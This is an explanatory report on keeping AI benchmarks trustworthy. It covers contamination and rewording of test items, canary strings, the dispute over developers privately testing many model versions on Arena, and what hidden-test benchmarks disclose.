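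**Regularly renewed questions** can remain open to inspection after each round. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone has to keep paying for new questions, and that changing the questions makes progress over time harder to interpret. Statistical linking can partly solve the second problem. The protection is temporary, because the next models may train on this year's questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent date does not prove that a question is new. A question written today may be based on an old text.

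**Reworded or generated items** are cheaper. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated MaxxBench and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from memorisation or from tuning to familiar tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder. Testing a model that could not have seen the originals would help separate these explanations.

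*CoEval* (2026), which uses generated questions, ran a more controlled test by making a very small model memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on them, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 84.5%, but on 100 fresh questions GPT-4o mini led by 81% to 74%. *CoEval* also found that none of 400 generated items shared a run of 13 words with any of 491 items from five public benchmarks. This rules out direct copying from those items, but not paraphrasing. Generated questions also need checking, because a wrong reference answer penalises models that answer correctly.

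An easier measure is to put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file so that developers can filter the file out of their training data. This depends on their cooperation, and copies of the questions often circulate without the string. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls for public tests that models can answer but not learn from.

### Private testing on Arena

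Arena, known as Chatbot Arena in 2025, has no fixed list of questions to memorise, because its voters write their own prompts. But companies could still gain an advantage by testing privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of Arena's head-to-head comparisons and 243 models. It found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

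Access to users' prompts was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 models to voters without announcing it, and officially listed only 47 as retired.

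The team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, to test the benefit of several attempts. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator, LMArena, disputed much of the study. It said that any developer could test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that ArenaHard is not representative of Arena. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but LMArena said this figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,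 shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

LMArena is right about gains from luck. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and the lucky one would probably have lost its lead with more votes. But new votes don't remove the advantage of choosing the best of 27 versions that really differ. LMArena considers this choice useful because it helps developers find their best model. It is less useful to a reader comparing companies if one has had 27 attempts and another only one. The blogger Simon Willison criticised an earlier LMArena response for not addressing this point.

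Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Under a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena still lets developers test several versions and shares the results of unreleased models only with their developers. If a developer then releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but developers can still compare several versions privately and choose which one to release.

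### What to disclose about a hidden test

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that combining a public test set with a restricted private one is now common. NitiBench+ divides its questions into a public validation set, a hidden test set for the leaderboard and a reserve of 672 questions in case the hidden set leaks. For each of 13 models, the score on the hidden set was within 0.07 points of the score on the full benchmark. If a new model then does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones, it has probably trained on the public set. A small gap is less informative, because it would also appear if both sets had leaked.

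Two other benchmarks show ways to run the hidden part. *PhenoBench* (2026) uses private health data, so developers submit a packaged model that the maintainers run offline. The developers never receive the questions, but they have to hand over their models, and the maintainers can process only a limited number of submissions by hand. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate software, accepts models through an interface, but only with a guarantee that the provider will not keep or misuse the data.

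| Benchmark | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *NitiBench+* | Validation questions | Test questions and reserve |
| M-GATE, by Burkert and colleagues | Method, results and sample questions that never count towards a score | All questions that count |
| *PhenoBench* | Task descriptions, code, artificial examples, overall results | Health data |
| *GUIGuard-Bench* | Public test set, prompts, scoring scripts | Private screenshots, annotations, individual answers |

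A benchmark with secret questions can still disclose nearly everything else. Readers need the number of questions in each part of the taxonomy, where the questions came from, the prompt template and the scoring code. GUIGuard-Bench also ties every private result to fixed versions of the dataset, code, prompts and judge model, and reports public and private scores separately. The Arena dispute suggests also disclosing how many model versions each developer tested and who has had access to the questions.

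None of this would reveal a wrong answer key or a missing passage. To find such errors, someone other than the benchmark's developers has to inspect the hidden questions and publish the error rate. Maintainers could also release a hidden set after replacing it, so that outsiders can check the old results. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* instead recommends that an independent party hold its "golden samples" and never release them. That protects a set that will stay in use, but once a set is retired, the chance to find past errors matters more than secrecy.
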